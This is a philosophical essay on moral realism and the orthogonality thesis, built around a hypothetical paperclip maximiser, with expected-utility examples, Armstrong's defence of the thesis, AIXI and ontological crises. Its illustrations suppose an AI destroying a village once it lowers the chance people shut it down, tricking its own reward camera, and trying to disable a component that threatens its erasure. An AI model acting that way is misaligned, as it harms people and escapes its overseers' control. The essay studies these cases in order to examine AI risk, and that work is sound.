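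Clarke-Doane then asks what would follow if ethics were like geometry. Every consistent ethical theory would be true of some set of properties. Besides what we ought to do, there would be what we ought* to do, where "ought*" belongs to a rival theory. Suppose killing one person would save five, and it is true both that we ought to kill the one and that we ought* not to. In geometry, a dispute ends once we learn that each side is right about its own kind of space. Here, we would still have to decide whether to kill the one, because we can't both do it and not do it.

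He concludes that questions about what to do require a single answer, unlike questions of pure geometry. He calls them "objective" in this sense, which is different from being independent of attitudes. The facts about each geometry are also independent of attitudes, but two sides in a dispute can both be right if each is describing a different geometry. He also concludes that facts alone, even facts about what we ought to do, can't settle what to do, because we still have to decide whether to be guided by "ought" or "ought*". He calls this the New Open Question Argument, and it extends an argument by G. E. Moore, who held that someone could know every descriptive fact about a thing and still sensibly ask whether it is good.

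One reply is that "ought" may pick out a more natural property than "ought*", one that marks a deeper division in the world. Clarke-Doane (2026), in *Comments on Williamson’s Good as Usual*, answers with a case from the philosopher Matti Eklund. Two communities use "tasty" for different properties, and the property one community likes happens to match the presence of a certain chemical element. Nobody would conclude that this community has better taste in food. Another reply is that no rival properties exist. Clarke-Doane answers that we could still ask whether to be guided by moral properties at all. To decide to rescue a drowning child, it seems enough to know that the child will die without help and that we can provide it.

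Berry makes a more difficult objection in *Morality and Mathematics Book Review*. She suggests that, leaving aside inner conflict and weakness of will, part of understanding the word "ought" is intending to do what one accepts that one ought to do. On this view, someone who learns about "ought*" and hesitates is reconsidering what they really ought to do. Clarke-Doane answers such objections by saying that if accepting an "ought" includes forming an intention, then the intention settles what to do, and he had claimed only that facts do not.

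Berry may well be right about how people use the word. On her account, a paperclip maximiser would not count as accepting that it ought to spare people, because it doesn't intend to. But it could still know, under another description, whatever fact makes it true that it ought to spare them. Eklund raises different doubts in *The Normative Pluriverse*, where he criticises how Clarke-Doane presents the challenge to realism and offers a version he considers better.

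The decoupling claim requires much less than Clarke-Doane's conclusion. We can call an act "clip-right" if no available alternative would lead to more paperclips. Whether an act is clip-right does not depend on anyone's attitudes, and the answer is the same for everyone. A paperclip maximiser chooses its acts by this property, while a conscientious person tries to choose by rightness. A realist can reject the New Open Question Argument entirely and insist that everyone, including the machine, should be guided by rightness. It would still be possible to build a machine guided by clip-rightness.

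### Why bad arithmetic makes bridges fall

A paperclip maximiser needs correct arithmetic to achieve its goal, but it can ignore rightness. Suppose a bridge hangs from twelve cables that share the load equally, and each can hold 40 tonnes, for a total of 480. An engineer who multiplies wrongly and gets 580 may approve the bridge for a load of 500 tonnes, and the cables will then break. Another engineer gets the total right but sees nothing wrong with forcing prisoners to build the bridge. This is a terrible moral mistake, but it doesn't change how much the cables can hold.

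Mistakes in arithmetic get in the way of almost any goal, because almost any goal involves counting, measuring or comparing. They would hinder both a charity distributing medicine and a gang planning a bank robbery. Moral mistakes get in the way of only some goals, most directly those that are themselves moral. For example, a doctor who wants to share out scarce organs fairly but has a false view of fairness will fail to do so.

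We can state the difference more exactly. Let U be the score by which a system ranks outcomes. Let a be the action it would choose with a correct belief, and b the action it chooses with a mistaken one. The cost of the mistake, by the system's own ranking, is

(the expected value of U after a) − (the expected value of U after b),

with both expectations worked out from correct beliefs. If the mistake is in arithmetic, a and b will often differ, and the cost will be positive whether U counts paperclips or cured patients. Now suppose that U counts paperclips and the mistake is a moral one that changes none of the system's predictions about paperclips. The system then chooses the same action either way, so the cost is zero.

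Moral mistakes can also get in the way of a goal that depends on other people. The engineer who uses forced labour may face sabotage, strikes or prison. But to avoid these he needs to predict what other people will do, and it helps to know what they believe is wrong. If the courts shared his moral mistake, he would have nothing to fear from them. Some realists would reply that moral facts help to explain how people behave. For example, slaves revolt partly because slavery is unjust. If so, a machine that tracked injustice might predict revolts better. It would be using moral facts to make predictions, as it uses facts about the strength of steel, and it could then prevent a revolt without freeing anyone.

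The contrast does not hold for all of mathematics. An engineer who rejects the Axiom of Choice will build the same bridges as one who accepts it. In this respect, the more remote parts of set theory are closer to morality than to arithmetic.

Some philosophers use a related difference to argue against moral realism. Gilbert Harman pointed out that scientists need mathematical principles to explain their observations but never seem to need moral ones. Paul Horwich, replying to Clarke-Doane's book, argues that ordinary mathematical beliefs are better justified than moral beliefs because of their role in science. Clarke-Doane answers that this argument requires a clear line between mathematical and physical things, which modern physics does not provide. Their dispute is about what justifies mathematical beliefs, whereas the bridge example depends only on the fact that people who calculate badly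 tend to fail. The example means that a realist can't defend moral truths by pointing to the kind of practical success that arithmetic has, but it does not show that there are no moral truths.

The difference makes decoupling much easier for morality than for mathematics. When engineers test machines and discard the ones that fail, they discard those with bad arithmetic, almost regardless of what the machines are for. They discard machines with bad morals only if they test for moral behaviour or for something that depends on it. A machine would have to be able to multiply to turn the earth into paperclips, but it might do so just as effectively without caring about morality.

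Even for arithmetic, the pressure to be correct applies only to a machine's calculations, not to its goal. If the pebble machine believed that 3 × 3 was 10, its heaps would be wrong by its own standard, and correcting the belief would help it make heaps of nine. But better arithmetic would not make it prefer heaps of seven. Many of the moral truths realists believe in are about which goals are worth having, and a machine can become very good at arithmetic without its goal changing.

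## What a future without morally relevant features would be

Suppose a paperclip maximiser turns everything within its reach into paperclips. People who say the resulting world has no moral worth can mean different things. They may mean that it has no morally relevant features, in which case it contains neither suffering nor friendship. Or they may mean only that it contains nothing good, which would also be true of a universe of endless torture. Neither claim means that there are no longer any moral truths.

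### Principles in an empty universe

"Pain is bad" is a general moral principle, while "Anna's toothache this morning was bad" states a particular moral fact, because it is about one episode. Fogal and Risberg (2019) argue in *The Metaphysics of Moral Explanations* that principles help explain particular facts. If an act was wrong because it was a lie, the full explanation is that it was a lie and that lying is wrong. In a universe of paperclips nobody lies, so no act is wrong for being a lie, but it can still be true that lying is wrong.

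A reply on AskPhilosophers, a website where philosophers answer questions from the public, reaches a similar conclusion. It says that no moral issues arise in a lifeless world, but that even before any thinking beings existed, it was true that if there were creatures like us, it would be wrong for them to be cruel to one another.

A statement about every lie can be true for a trivial reason. If there are no lies, "every lie is wrong" and "every lie is right" are both true, because neither has any exceptions. A realist wants moral principles to be more than trivially true, and one solution is to make them cover every possible lie as well as every actual one. The philosopher Selim Berker formulates principles this way, and treats them as summaries of what explains what in particular cases. Fogal and Risberg instead think of a principle as a law that connects two properties. They compare it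 with the connection between being crimson and being red, which holds even in a world where nothing is crimson. In the same way, torture could be wrong in a universe with nobody to torture.

According to Väyrynen (2021), the conventional view is that pure moral laws, which don't depend on any contingent non-moral facts, are necessary, meaning they couldn't have been different. Some philosophers disagree. In *Scanlon's modal metaphysics*, Rosen (2020) argues that Scanlon would do best to treat some of his pure principles as contingent. But even if moral principles could have been different, it doesn't follow that a machine could change them. The law of gravity might also have been different, yet nobody can change it by moving matter around.

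Some particular moral facts about the past also remain true, such as that certain people were kind and that killing them was wrong. If the universe of paperclips has no value, or is worse than the one it replaced, that is a moral fact too.

### No moral difference without some other difference

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supervenience in Ethics* gives the example of a bank manager who wrongfully embezzles a client's money. If a second act were exactly like it, with the same theft, trust and consequences, it seems impossible that the second act could be right. Philosophers say that the moral supervenes on the non-moral, meaning that there can be no moral difference without some non-moral difference. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science describes supervenience in general, roughly, as the idea that if we duplicated the base states, we would also duplicate whatever supervenes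 on them.

We can apply this to whole worlds. As before, let M(s) be how morally good a state s is, and let B(s) be a complete description of s in non-moral terms. If two states with the same B must have the same M, then there is some rule f such that

M(s) = f(B(s)).

A paperclip maximiser changes B(s) by taking people and cities apart. This changes M(s) but not f, which represents the moral principles. Suppose f gives a flourishing civilisation a value of 100 and a universe of paperclips 0. The principles imply the fall from 100 to 0, so it can't be evidence against them. Realists deny that wrongness depends on people's feelings. If it did, the machine might change f by changing or killing the people.

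This argument needs a fairly strong form of supervenience. A weaker form requires things with the same non-moral properties to be morally alike only within a single possible world. Utilitarian principles could then hold in one world and Kantian ones in another. A defender of the machine might claim that the paperclip future has its own morality, in which paperclips are good. Strong supervenience rules this out by requiring things with the same non-moral properties to be morally alike across worlds too. As Fogal and Risberg explain, it holds if the basic moral principles are necessary, because they are then the same in every possible world. Those who think the principles are contingent need a different answer, but they can still say that rearranging matter doesn't change the principles.

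This shows how a realist can believe both that moral truths are fixed and that a machine can destroy everything valuable. It doesn't prove that there are moral truths. An error theorist can accept supervenience too, since a world with no moral facts has no moral differences.

It also shows why a neutral future can still be harmful. A universe of paperclips with a value of 0 may be neutral in itself, but it is a disaster if it replaces a civilisation worth 100 and an improvement if it replaces a universe of torment worth −100.

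### The paperclip universe under rival theories of value

Hedonists think that pleasure is the only thing good in itself and pain the only thing bad in itself. If neither the paperclips nor the machine can feel anything, a universe containing only them has zero value on this view.

Whether the machine can feel pleasure depends partly on what pleasure is. In *AI Wellbeing* (2025), Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini distinguish theories that treat it as a kind of experience from theories that treat it as a kind of attitude. They conclude that language agents, which are artificial agents built around language models, probably have no pleasure if it is an experience but may have some if it is an attitude. A paperclip maximiser with the right attitude towards its paperclips might then have pleasure without having experiences as people usually understand them.

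Preference theories make the machine's success harder to dismiss. If someone's life goes well when they get what they want, then a machine that wants paperclips and gets them seems to have a life that is going extremely well. Mogensen, in *Desire fulfilment and consciousness*, notes that it is far from obvious that satisfied desires require consciousness. He is not convinced, though, that desire theorists have to accept welfare without consciousness. They could hold that getting what one wants is good for someone only if it involves positive feeling. They could also count only genuine desires. *AI Welfare and the Problem of Genuine Desire* explains that many desire theorists already exclude certain compulsions, and if a genuine desire must be connected to experience, an unconscious machine has none.

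*Artificial Persons* (2026) describes several other philosophers who think an AI system could matter morally without being conscious, including one who gives weight to sufficiently complex preferences and goals. A single fixed goal might not be complex enough, even if the machine's plans for achieving it are.

Even if the machine's preference counts, someone has to decide how much. The number of paperclips can't settle this. If an engineer multiplied every value of the machine's score U by 1,000, the machine would still make the same choices, so a huge score does not show that it has a huge amount of welfare. The people it killed easily outweigh it if its goal counts as one preference among billions, but it outweighs everyone if each paperclip counts as another satisfied preference.

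In a series of essays about AI systems with different values from ours, the philosopher Carlsmith rejects the view that satisfying preferences is all that matters, partly because of cases like paperclip maximisers and sadists. But he thinks we should still give some weight to what others want. He would not want us to kill peaceful aliens who like paperclips, or take over their factories, just to put the metal to better use.

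Such restraint may not depend on welfare. Mogensen's *Once More Without Feeling* discusses a distinction between promoting others' welfare and respecting rational agents' authority to run their own lives. If an unconscious machine were a rational agent in this sense, people might owe it respect even though nothing could be good or bad for it. That would affect how people should treat the machine, but would not make a universe of paperclips any better.

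According to objective-list theories, certain things are good for someone whether or not they bring pleasure or satisfy a desire. Common examples are knowledge, friendship and achievement. The paperclip universe has no friendship, but the machine that made it would know a great deal of physics and engineering. *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), a survey of experts, lists possessing goods such as knowledge as a possible ground for welfare in a system with no experiences. Someone who accepts this can't say that the universe has no morally relevant features while the machine is still running, but they can say that the machine's knowledge doesn't make up for the absence of the other goods on the list.

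### Moore's two worlds

Everything so far has depended on whether something in the universe has a mind, or at least preferences or knowledge. G. E. Moore once argued, in the "Hedonism" chapter of *Principia Ethica* (1903), that a world could be valuable without any of these. He was answering Henry Sidgwick, who had written that nobody would think it rational to aim at beauty in nature "apart from any possible contemplation of it by human beings". Sidgwick thought people should seek beauty and knowledge only as far as they contribute to happiness or to the excellence of human life.

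Moore asked readers to imagine two worlds. One has mountains, rivers, sunsets and stars, arranged as beautifully as possible. The other is a heap of filth. No human can ever live in or see either world. Moore thought it was still better for the beautiful world to exist, and that people who could achieve nothing better would have a duty to produce it rather than the ugly one. He admitted that nobody was likely to face this choice, and that some effects on conscious beings should always come before mere beauty.

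If Moore was right, the value of a universe of paperclips would depend on how beautiful or ugly it was, so it might not be neutral. A machine could then make things worse by turning lifeless planets into paperclips, even if nobody would ever have seen the planets.

Moore did not hold this view firmly. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moore's Moral Philosophy* (2005), he wrote later in the same book that beauty on its own has little value and may have none. In *Ethics* (1912) he implied that everything good in itself involves some state of consciousness, which brought him closer to Sidgwick.

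His principle of organic unities explains why beauty could still matter. It holds that the value of a whole can differ from the total value of its parts. Let a be the value of admiring something beautiful, b the value of the beautiful thing on its own, and c the extra value of the whole when someone admires a beautiful thing that really exists. The total is

a + b + c.

Moore thought that c was large and that b was tiny or zero. If a is 5, b is 1 and c is 20, a person enjoying a real sunset is worth 26. If nobody is left to see the sunset, only the 1 remains. So even if paperclips were as beautiful as sunsets, a universe of them would lack nearly everything Moore valued. The machine's abilities would add little, since in 1903 he thought knowledge had little or no value in itself, and he never thought achievement had any.

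Moore also tested whether something is good in itself by imagining a universe containing only that thing. A successful paperclip maximiser would come close to creating a universe containing only paperclips, which few people would think good.

### Conscious machines, suffering and the dead

The paperclip maximiser in the standard story could be conscious and, as Carlsmith points out, still kill everyone and turn the galaxies into paperclips. But if it enjoys its work, a hedonist has to count that enjoyment. If it also builds trillions of conscious machines that all enjoy running its factories, a hedonist who adds up pleasure might conclude that this future is better than ours would have been. Avoiding this conclusion requires a theory on which other things matter too, such as friendship or an interest in something besides paperclips.

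*Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, questions the assumption that AIs with goals unlike ours would lack moral value, and suggests that this assumption often comes from the stereotype of the paperclip maximiser. The criticism is fair, though limited. The example shows that a machine could have a worthless goal, but it isn't evidence of how many machines would be unconscious.

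The opposite problem arises if the machine causes suffering. For example, it might predict how people will resist it by running simulations so detailed that the simulated people feel pain. While the simulations run, the world has morally relevant features, and they are terrible. Such a future could be much worse than an empty universe, even if the machine later deletes the simulations and leaves nothing but paperclips, so calling it "a future without moral worth" would badly understate what was wrong with it.

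A description of the end state can also leave out how the machine brought it about. Suppose a century of human flourishing is worth 100, a century of paperclips is worth 0, and people would otherwise have flourished for ten more centuries. The machine's takeover then reduces total value by 1,000, in addition to whatever is bad about the killing itself. Many people would add that killing everyone is wrong even if it raised the total.

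This is compatible with supervenience. One universe might always have contained only paperclips, while another contains the same paperclips after a machine has killed everyone. The two may be identical now, but their histories differ, so a great wrong can have happened in one and not the other.

Carlsmith separates the killing from the waste by imagining a group of people who love making paperclips. They obey the law, harm nobody and grow rich through fair trade. Eventually they control most of the future's resources, while everyone else keeps plenty of room for other things. He still thinks turning nearly everything else into paperclips would be a catastrophic waste, but a very different kind of wrong from murdering people and taking what they own.

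### How strong the claim has to be

What a machine would have to do to produce a future with no morally relevant features at all depends on what matters morally. If hedonism is true, an unconscious machine surrounded by paperclips is enough. If unconscious preferences or knowledge also matter, the machine has to switch itself off or turn itself into paperclips too. If beauty and ugliness matter even when no one perceives them, as Moore held in his early work, even that might not be enough, because the paperclips could still be beautiful or ugly.

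A machine that kills everyone to make paperclips has not acted well, even if it enjoys making them and they are beautiful. That is enough to answer the argument that intelligence guarantees goodness, so the answer doesn't depend on a future without morally relevant features. The decoupling claim doesn't depend on one either, because a machine's target can be independent of moral truth whether the world it produces is neutral, slightly good or horrifying.

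The warning requires only that the future could be much worse than it might have been. Most theories that give real weight to human happiness, friendship or the enjoyment of beauty imply this. A theory on which only suffering matters does not, because a universe of unfeeling paperclips contains no suffering, and a hedonist might reject the claim if the machines were numerous and happy enough. People who give the warning therefore need some view about what is worth keeping, whereas the decoupling claim can be true whichever theory of value is correct.

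## How a physical system can pursue a target that ignores moral truth

A system's target can be independent of moral truth because moral laws, if there are any, do not limit what a machine can do in the way physical laws do. Nothing can break a physical law, but, as *Against Coercion* (2026) points out, people can break a moral law even though they have an obligation not to. If it is wrong to destroy a village, that fact alone does not stop a bulldozer. An explanation of why a machine moves as it does can therefore leave out moral truth, unless some part of the machine responds to it.

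### The choice rule

Suppose a machine has several possible actions. For each action a, it estimates P(s given a), the probability that the world will end up in state s if it takes that action. It also has a score U(s) for every state. It then chooses the action a that maximises

the sum over all states s of P(s given a) × U(s).

This sum is the action's expected score. Suppose U counts paperclips, and one factory setting makes 10 half the time and 4 the other half. Its expected score is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 4 = 7, so the machine ranks it above a setting that always makes 6.

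A computer can carry out each step. One program makes the predictions, another counts the paperclips in each predicted state, and a third compares the totals. The world has too many possible states for any computer to list, so a real machine would have to approximate the sum, but approximating it doesn't require moral judgement either.

Facts enter the rule through P. If the machine learns that a supplier has run out of steel, it will expect fewer paperclips from any plan that uses that supplier. The ranking of outcomes enters through U. A true belief about morality can therefore change the machine's choice only if it changes a prediction or if U refers to moral value.

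Some philosophers think a moral belief can motivate by itself, and a mind with such beliefs would not follow this rule. *the domain of orthogonality*, a forum post, argues that self-motivating moral truths would rule out a large part of the range of minds that Bostrom thinks possible. But the machine described here has no mechanism by which a belief could rewrite U, and the claim that every intelligent system must have one needs a separate argument.

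### Two plans and a village

Suppose the machine has two plans. Plan A makes 100 paperclips and destroys a village, which has a moral value of −1000. Plan B makes 90 paperclips and harms nobody, so its moral value is 0. Suppose also that these moral values are objectively correct and that the machine knows them. Let

U = number of paperclips + λ × moral value,

where λ (lambda) is the weight the machine gives to moral value. Plan A then scores 100 − 1000λ, and plan B scores 90.

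If λ is 0, the machine picks plan A and destroys the village for ten extra paperclips. The two plans tie when λ is 0.01, and the machine picks plan B only above that value. At 0.02, for example, plan A scores 80.

λ is a fact about the machine, perhaps a number in its memory, and it depends on what the programmers or the training process put there. The truth of the moral values does not determine it, so λ could be 0 even if the value of −1000 were as certain as any theorem. Similarly, a shopper can know exactly how much sugar each cereal contains and ignore it when deciding what to buy.

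Moral knowledge makes a difference once λ is above 0. Suppose λ is 0.015, and the machine wrongly believes that destroying the village has a moral value of only −500. Plan A then scores 92.5, and the machine goes ahead. If it learns the correct value, plan A scores 85, and the machine spares the village. But λ could also be negative. At −0.01, plan A scores 110, and the machine would use better moral knowledge to find morally worse plans.

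A machine with λ at 0 may still spare the village if it predicts that attacking would lower its score. Suppose it predicts a 20% chance that people nearby will respond to the attack by closing the factory before it makes anything. Plan A's expected score falls to 0.8 × 100 = 80, so the machine picks plan B. If it then finds a way to reduce that chance to 5%, plan A's expected score rises to 95, and the machine picks plan A and attacks the village.

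A realist can say that the machine ought to give moral value a much higher weight, perhaps one so high that no number of paperclips could justify killing anyone. That may well be true, but the machine still chooses by the weight it has. *Against Coercion* argues that if moral realism is true, a future AI that is a genuine moral agent will align with objective values whatever its designers want. Even if this is right, it doesn't apply to a machine with λ at 0, which is not a moral agent in that sense.

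### Bostrom's thesis and its exceptions

The orthogonality thesis is much more general than the village example, which involves one machine and one worthless goal. Bostrom pictures a graph with intelligence on one axis and final goals on the other, and claims that more or less every point on it represents a logically possible agent.

The words "more or less" allow for some exceptions. A very simple system might not have enough memory for a very complicated goal. A goal may also have to be connected to a system's decision-making to count as the system's own, which takes processing power. And a machine that can rewrite itself might not stay intelligent for long if becoming stupid were an urgent goal. None of these exceptions rules out a superintelligent paperclip maximiser, because its goal takes little memory, the choice rule connects that goal to every decision, and greater intelligence helps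 the machine achieve it.

Bostrom also cautions that a goal can be possible for a superintelligence but hard to instill. Even people who knew how to build the intelligent part might struggle to give it the goal they had in mind.

*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) states the thesis more cautiously, saying that successfully training a very capable system does not guarantee that it will have any particular final goal, such as the objective moral good. This weaker version is enough to answer the argument that intelligence guarantees goodness. Someone could accept it and still think that many strange combinations of intelligence and goals are impossible.

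### Armstrong's defence

Bostrom argued for the thesis only briefly. Armstrong defends it at length in *General Purpose Intelligence*. In *General purpose intelligence*, an earlier draft he posted online, he explains that he wanted to answer people who assume a clever enough AI would work out the right morality. He wrote that the paper would succeed if it made them argue for this view instead of taking it for granted.

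Armstrong admits that the thesis is false if taken literally. Some goals refer to the agent's own intelligence. An agent that wanted to be much less efficient, for example, would probably never have become intelligent. Other goals are too complicated to use. No agent could function if its goal took five planets' worth of material to write down, or if checking what the goal was took twenty years. Armstrong sets these goals aside and claims only that highly intelligent agents with more or less any other goal can exist. He does not claim that an agent could move smoothly from one goal to another while staying equally intelligent.

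His first example is AIXI, an idealised agent devised by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter. AIXI receives observations and a numerical reward. It considers every computable hypothesis about how its actions affect its future observations and rewards. Simpler hypotheses start with exponentially higher probabilities, and AIXI revises the probabilities as evidence comes in. It then takes the action with the highest expected future reward. AIXI is therefore applying the choice rule, using every computable hypothesis to work out P. It would pursue reward by the same method whether the reward came from making paperclips or from feeding people.

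Armstrong's description of AIXI as the theoretically best agent of its kind needs some qualification. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) explains that no other agent has a higher expected reward under AIXI's own starting probabilities, but another agent may do better in a particular environment. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) gives examples of starting probabilities that make AIXI behave very badly. It also shows that if we measure intelligence using different starting probabilities from AIXI's, AIXI can score close to the minimum. Hutter's *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* proves a more modest result, that no other policy does at least as well as AIXI in every environment and better in at least one. These limits apply to pursuing rewards in general, and don't make AIXI any better at pursuing rewards for kindness than rewards for paperclips.

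AIXI also pursues the reward signal rather than what the signal is supposed to measure. If a camera counted the paperclips, AIXI might get more reward by holding a photograph of paperclips in front of the lens. According to Arbital, a computable version called AIXI-tl can pursue only functions of its sensory data, and it would not be easy to adapt it to pursue making large diamonds in the outside world. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) extends AIXI from rewards to a general class of utility functions, but these still depend on the agent's history of actions and observations.

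AIXI is therefore a poor example of a machine that pursues paperclips, but it is still a good example of decoupling, because its target ignores moral truth. That target is a number in a reward channel, and an agent pursuing it could trick its own camera and let everyone starve.

The more serious limitation is that nobody can build AIXI, because no computer can carry out its calculations. Armstrong responds by imagining that an agent like AIXI, with the same impossible resources, had to design a machine that could exist in our universe and would pursue the same goal. Although the agent itself could not exist, if it could design such a machine, then the machine is physically possible.

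Someone who thinks such a system would fail has to say that there is some goal G that no efficient real-world algorithm could have. Armstrong points out that a human society with a million years, huge resources and a strong desire to build such an algorithm would then fail. No pattern of training or evolutionary pressures could produce one either. Even a rich and determined society could not achieve G by its own efforts, because Armstrong counts a society that pursues a goal as a kind of algorithm.

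Armstrong acknowledges that these claims all follow from the first and only show how strong it is. They are not independent evidence against it. Someone who believes that no machine could be both superintelligent and devoted to paperclips will also believe that a million years of research would not produce one.

The claim about societies is the hardest to believe. Arbital imagines aliens who offer a million dollars' worth of new wealth for every paperclip. People would have no special difficulty working out how to make a lot of paperclips. They would ask how many each policy would produce and look for policies that would produce more, and they would keep growing food.

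A machine that wanted paperclips for their own sake would need to answer the same questions as these people, even though they want only the money and would stop if the aliens stopped paying. What Arbital calls the strong form of the thesis is that pursuing a goal for its own sake need not be any harder than working out how to achieve it for pay. This would be false if, for example, any machine intelligent enough to notice that paperclips are pointless would stop wanting them. The decoupling claim needs only the weak form, which is that some possible agent pursues the goal.

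### An oracle and a list of plans

Armstrong's argument uses an oracle, by which he means a superintelligent AI that accurately answers questions about the world, such as what would happen if a government adopted a certain policy. Suppose someone connects an oracle to a less capable AI that has goal G. The less capable AI thinks of plans, asks the oracle what each would lead to, and carries out the one that best achieves G. Together they form a superintelligent system with goal G. In terms of the choice rule, the oracle supplies P and the other AI supplies U.

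If no superintelligence could have goal G, then nobody could build an oracle. A critic might answer that a superintelligent oracle would have good goals and would lie or refuse to help. Armstrong points out that any superintelligence has to predict the results of its actions to choose between them. The critic therefore has to explain why a machine could have this skill only with certain goals, and would lose it if those goals changed.

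Armstrong distinguishes two ways the thesis could be false. "Incompleteness" means that no superintelligence we design could have goals from certain large categories. "Convergence" means that all superintelligences would end up with one of a small set of goals. *a tale of 2 5 orthogonality theses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticizes him for spending most of the paper attacking convergence, when incompleteness alone would refute the thesis. Armstrong does say his argument also counts against incompleteness, but more weakly.

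The complaint is a fair objection to the orthogonality thesis but does little to weaken the decoupling claim. Suppose no superintelligence could want to calculate digits of pi or count grains of sand, but one could still want paperclips. Its target could then be independent of moral truth. To refute the decoupling claim, a critic would have to rule out every such independent target, which comes close to arguing that superintelligences converge on moral goals.

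Armstrong argues against convergence by considering immoral designers who expect it. They would do all they could to prevent it, programming their machine to ignore morality and trying to stop its goals from drifting. If convergence were true, they would have to fail every time. He also repeats an online commentator's question about how good a chess computer would have to become before it started feeding the hungry.

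However, designers can fail every time because their goal is impossible. They could never build a superintelligence that sincerely believed that 2 + 2 = 5 and used this belief in all its calculations, no matter how many precautions they took. Arbital considers this example as an objection to the argument that some minds are likely to want paperclips because the number of possible minds is enormous. The same reasoning seems to make it just as likely that some brilliant minds believe that 2 + 2 = 5.

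The comparison does not hold because bad arithmetic, as in the bridge example, gets in the way of almost any goal. But replacing a U that counts happy children with one that counts paperclips does not cause any errors in calculation. Someone who believes in convergence needs to identify something that fails in a machine with a worthless goal, as the bridge fails when its engineer multiplies wrongly. Calling the goal worthless is not enough, because everyone already agrees that the paperclip maximiser's goal is worthless.

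### Minds that don't come apart

The choice rule keeps predictions and goals in separate places, but human minds don't seem to work this way. In the LessWrong post *Why I Moved from AI to Neuroscience* and the comments below it, davidad (2012) rejected the idea that one could attach the goal of making paperclips to a superintelligence. In a comment he later disowned, he wrote that he expected such a machine to put its compulsion on hold while it developed new technologies, or to remove it by rewriting itself. In another comment, he argued that humans certainly can't be divided into an intelligent part and a part that has the goals. He cited akrasia, acting against one's own better judgement, as evidence.

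Vladimir Nesov, another commenter, answered that humans are not divided this way, but that this doesn't show they couldn't be. Evolution does not produce neat designs, so the lack of a neat division in humans is only weak evidence about what engineers could build. Birds use their wings for both lift and thrust, for example, but engineers built aeroplanes with wings for lift and separate engines for thrust.

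Wei Dai agreed with davidad that there were no good arguments at the time for separating intelligence from goals, at least in a strong sense. But he didn't find this reassuring, and cited Yudkowsky's view that human values are complex and easy to get slightly but disastrously wrong, so most ways of building an AI would miss them even if the builders tried to capture them.

The orthogonality thesis requires only that some workable design has the goal. It doesn't require every mind to have a separate part for U, and Arbital says explicitly that particular designs may restrict which goals are possible. The objection is stronger if it is about efficiency. A critic could accept that AIXI keeps its reward separate from its predictions but point out that it needs impossible amounts of computing power. Perhaps any mind that could fit inside a real computer would have to mix the two.

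A mind that mixes intelligence and goals can still have bad goals. Armstrong discusses minds without a separate utility function, including humans and neural networks. He observes that brilliant scientists have ranged from the humanitarian Darwin to Shirō Ishii, whom he lists among the few known to have acted in evil ways. He thinks that if people can build human-level AI at all, they could probably build one with any goal a human has ever had.

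Someone with a gun to their head will work hard at almost any task, and the gun does not make them less intelligent. Armstrong also suggests combining the threatening and threatened roles in a single program. One part checks whether the number of paperclips is rising and threatens to erase the rest of the program if it isn't. The rest only needs to be intelligent and have survival as a goal. The whole system would then work at making paperclips, although no part of it need value them for their own sake. The intelligent part might try to disable the part that threatens it, but the system would then be pursuing its own survival, which is not a moral goal either.

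*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) revives the factoring objection. It notes that classical decision theory assumes an agent's knowledge is independent of its values, and argues that evolved intelligence is "inherently value-laden" because what an organism learns depends on what it needs to survive and flourish. On this view, scenarios that completely separate knowledge from values are highly unrealistic.

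No real mind can learn everything, and its goals affect what it learns, so it gains knowledge that is useful for those goals, whatever they are. Some parasitic wasps learn which smells lead to the caterpillars in which they lay their eggs, and this knowledge serves the wasps, not the caterpillars. A paperclip maximiser with limited time would likewise learn more about steel than about poetry. Its intelligence would reflect values in the sense that its goal of making paperclips would have shaped everything it knew.

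davidad had another argument against intelligent paperclip maximisers. Such a machine could improve itself only by creating modified versions, but those versions might secretly stop caring about paperclips. If it refused to take the risk, other machines that evolved faster would defeat it. This is a real difficulty for any machine that wants its successors to share its goal. But it would be just as hard for a machine that wanted to protect people, so it gives no advantage to moral goals.

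If the best-informed doubts about the thesis are right, the outlook may be worse. According to Arbital, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano thinks there is a significant probability that powerful systems can stably hold only some goals. One reason is that designers might be able to supervise only goals about a system's own sense data. In the comments on the Arbital page, he calls 99% confidence in a demanding version of the thesis "clearly crazy", but adds that if the thesis fails, it is much more likely to fail for human values than for paperclips.

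### When the machine's picture of the world changes

So far, U has been a score for states of the world, as if the machine had one fixed way of describing them. Armstrong mentions subtle problems about measuring goals and sets them aside. But an intelligent machine will revise its model of the world, and the new model may not contain the things the machine's goal was about.

de Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, calls this an ontological crisis. An ontology, in this sense, is the model of the world that an agent uses to make and evaluate predictions. His example is a machine that learned classical physics and has the goal of keeping a region of space at a certain temperature. Its designers defined temperature by the movement of atoms. If it then adopts quantum physics, its new model may not refer to atoms at all, and the machine can no longer work out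 U for any state. The sum in the choice rule then has no value, however good the machine's predictions are.

AIXI avoids the problem because its reward is part of its input, and the possible inputs stay the same whatever theory it adopts. De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory because designers usually care about what happens in the outside world, and the reward is only a proxy for that.

He proposes translating the old goal into the new model. For each state t in the new model, the machine works out φ(s given t), the probability that t corresponds to state s in the old model. The new score of t is then

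the sum over all old states s of φ(s given t) × U(s).

To find φ, his method searches for translations in both directions that let each model reproduce the other's predictions as closely as possible. These include predictions about what each action leads to and what the agent will observe.

De Blanc tested this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor with four positions and has the goal of standing at the right-hand end. It can see only whether it is at the left end, at the right end or in between. It then discovers that the corridor has five positions. The best translation from ten runs of his program matched the old ends with the new ends and split the new middle position almost equally between the two old inner positions. The right-hand end therefore kept its score of 1, and every other position scored 0, as we would expect.

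If the agent had instead wanted to stand in the third of the four positions, the same translation would give the new fourth position a score of 1 and the new middle position a score of about 0.5. The agent could act on this new goal, but it would now count standing in the middle as a partial success, which it never did under the old goal.

De Blanc describes the method as ad hoc and says it would take too much computation for large models. So we can't assume that a paperclip maximiser would keep a recognisable version of its goal every time it adopted a new theory of physics. It might make things that resemble paperclips only by the standards of the new theory, or it might have no usable goal left.

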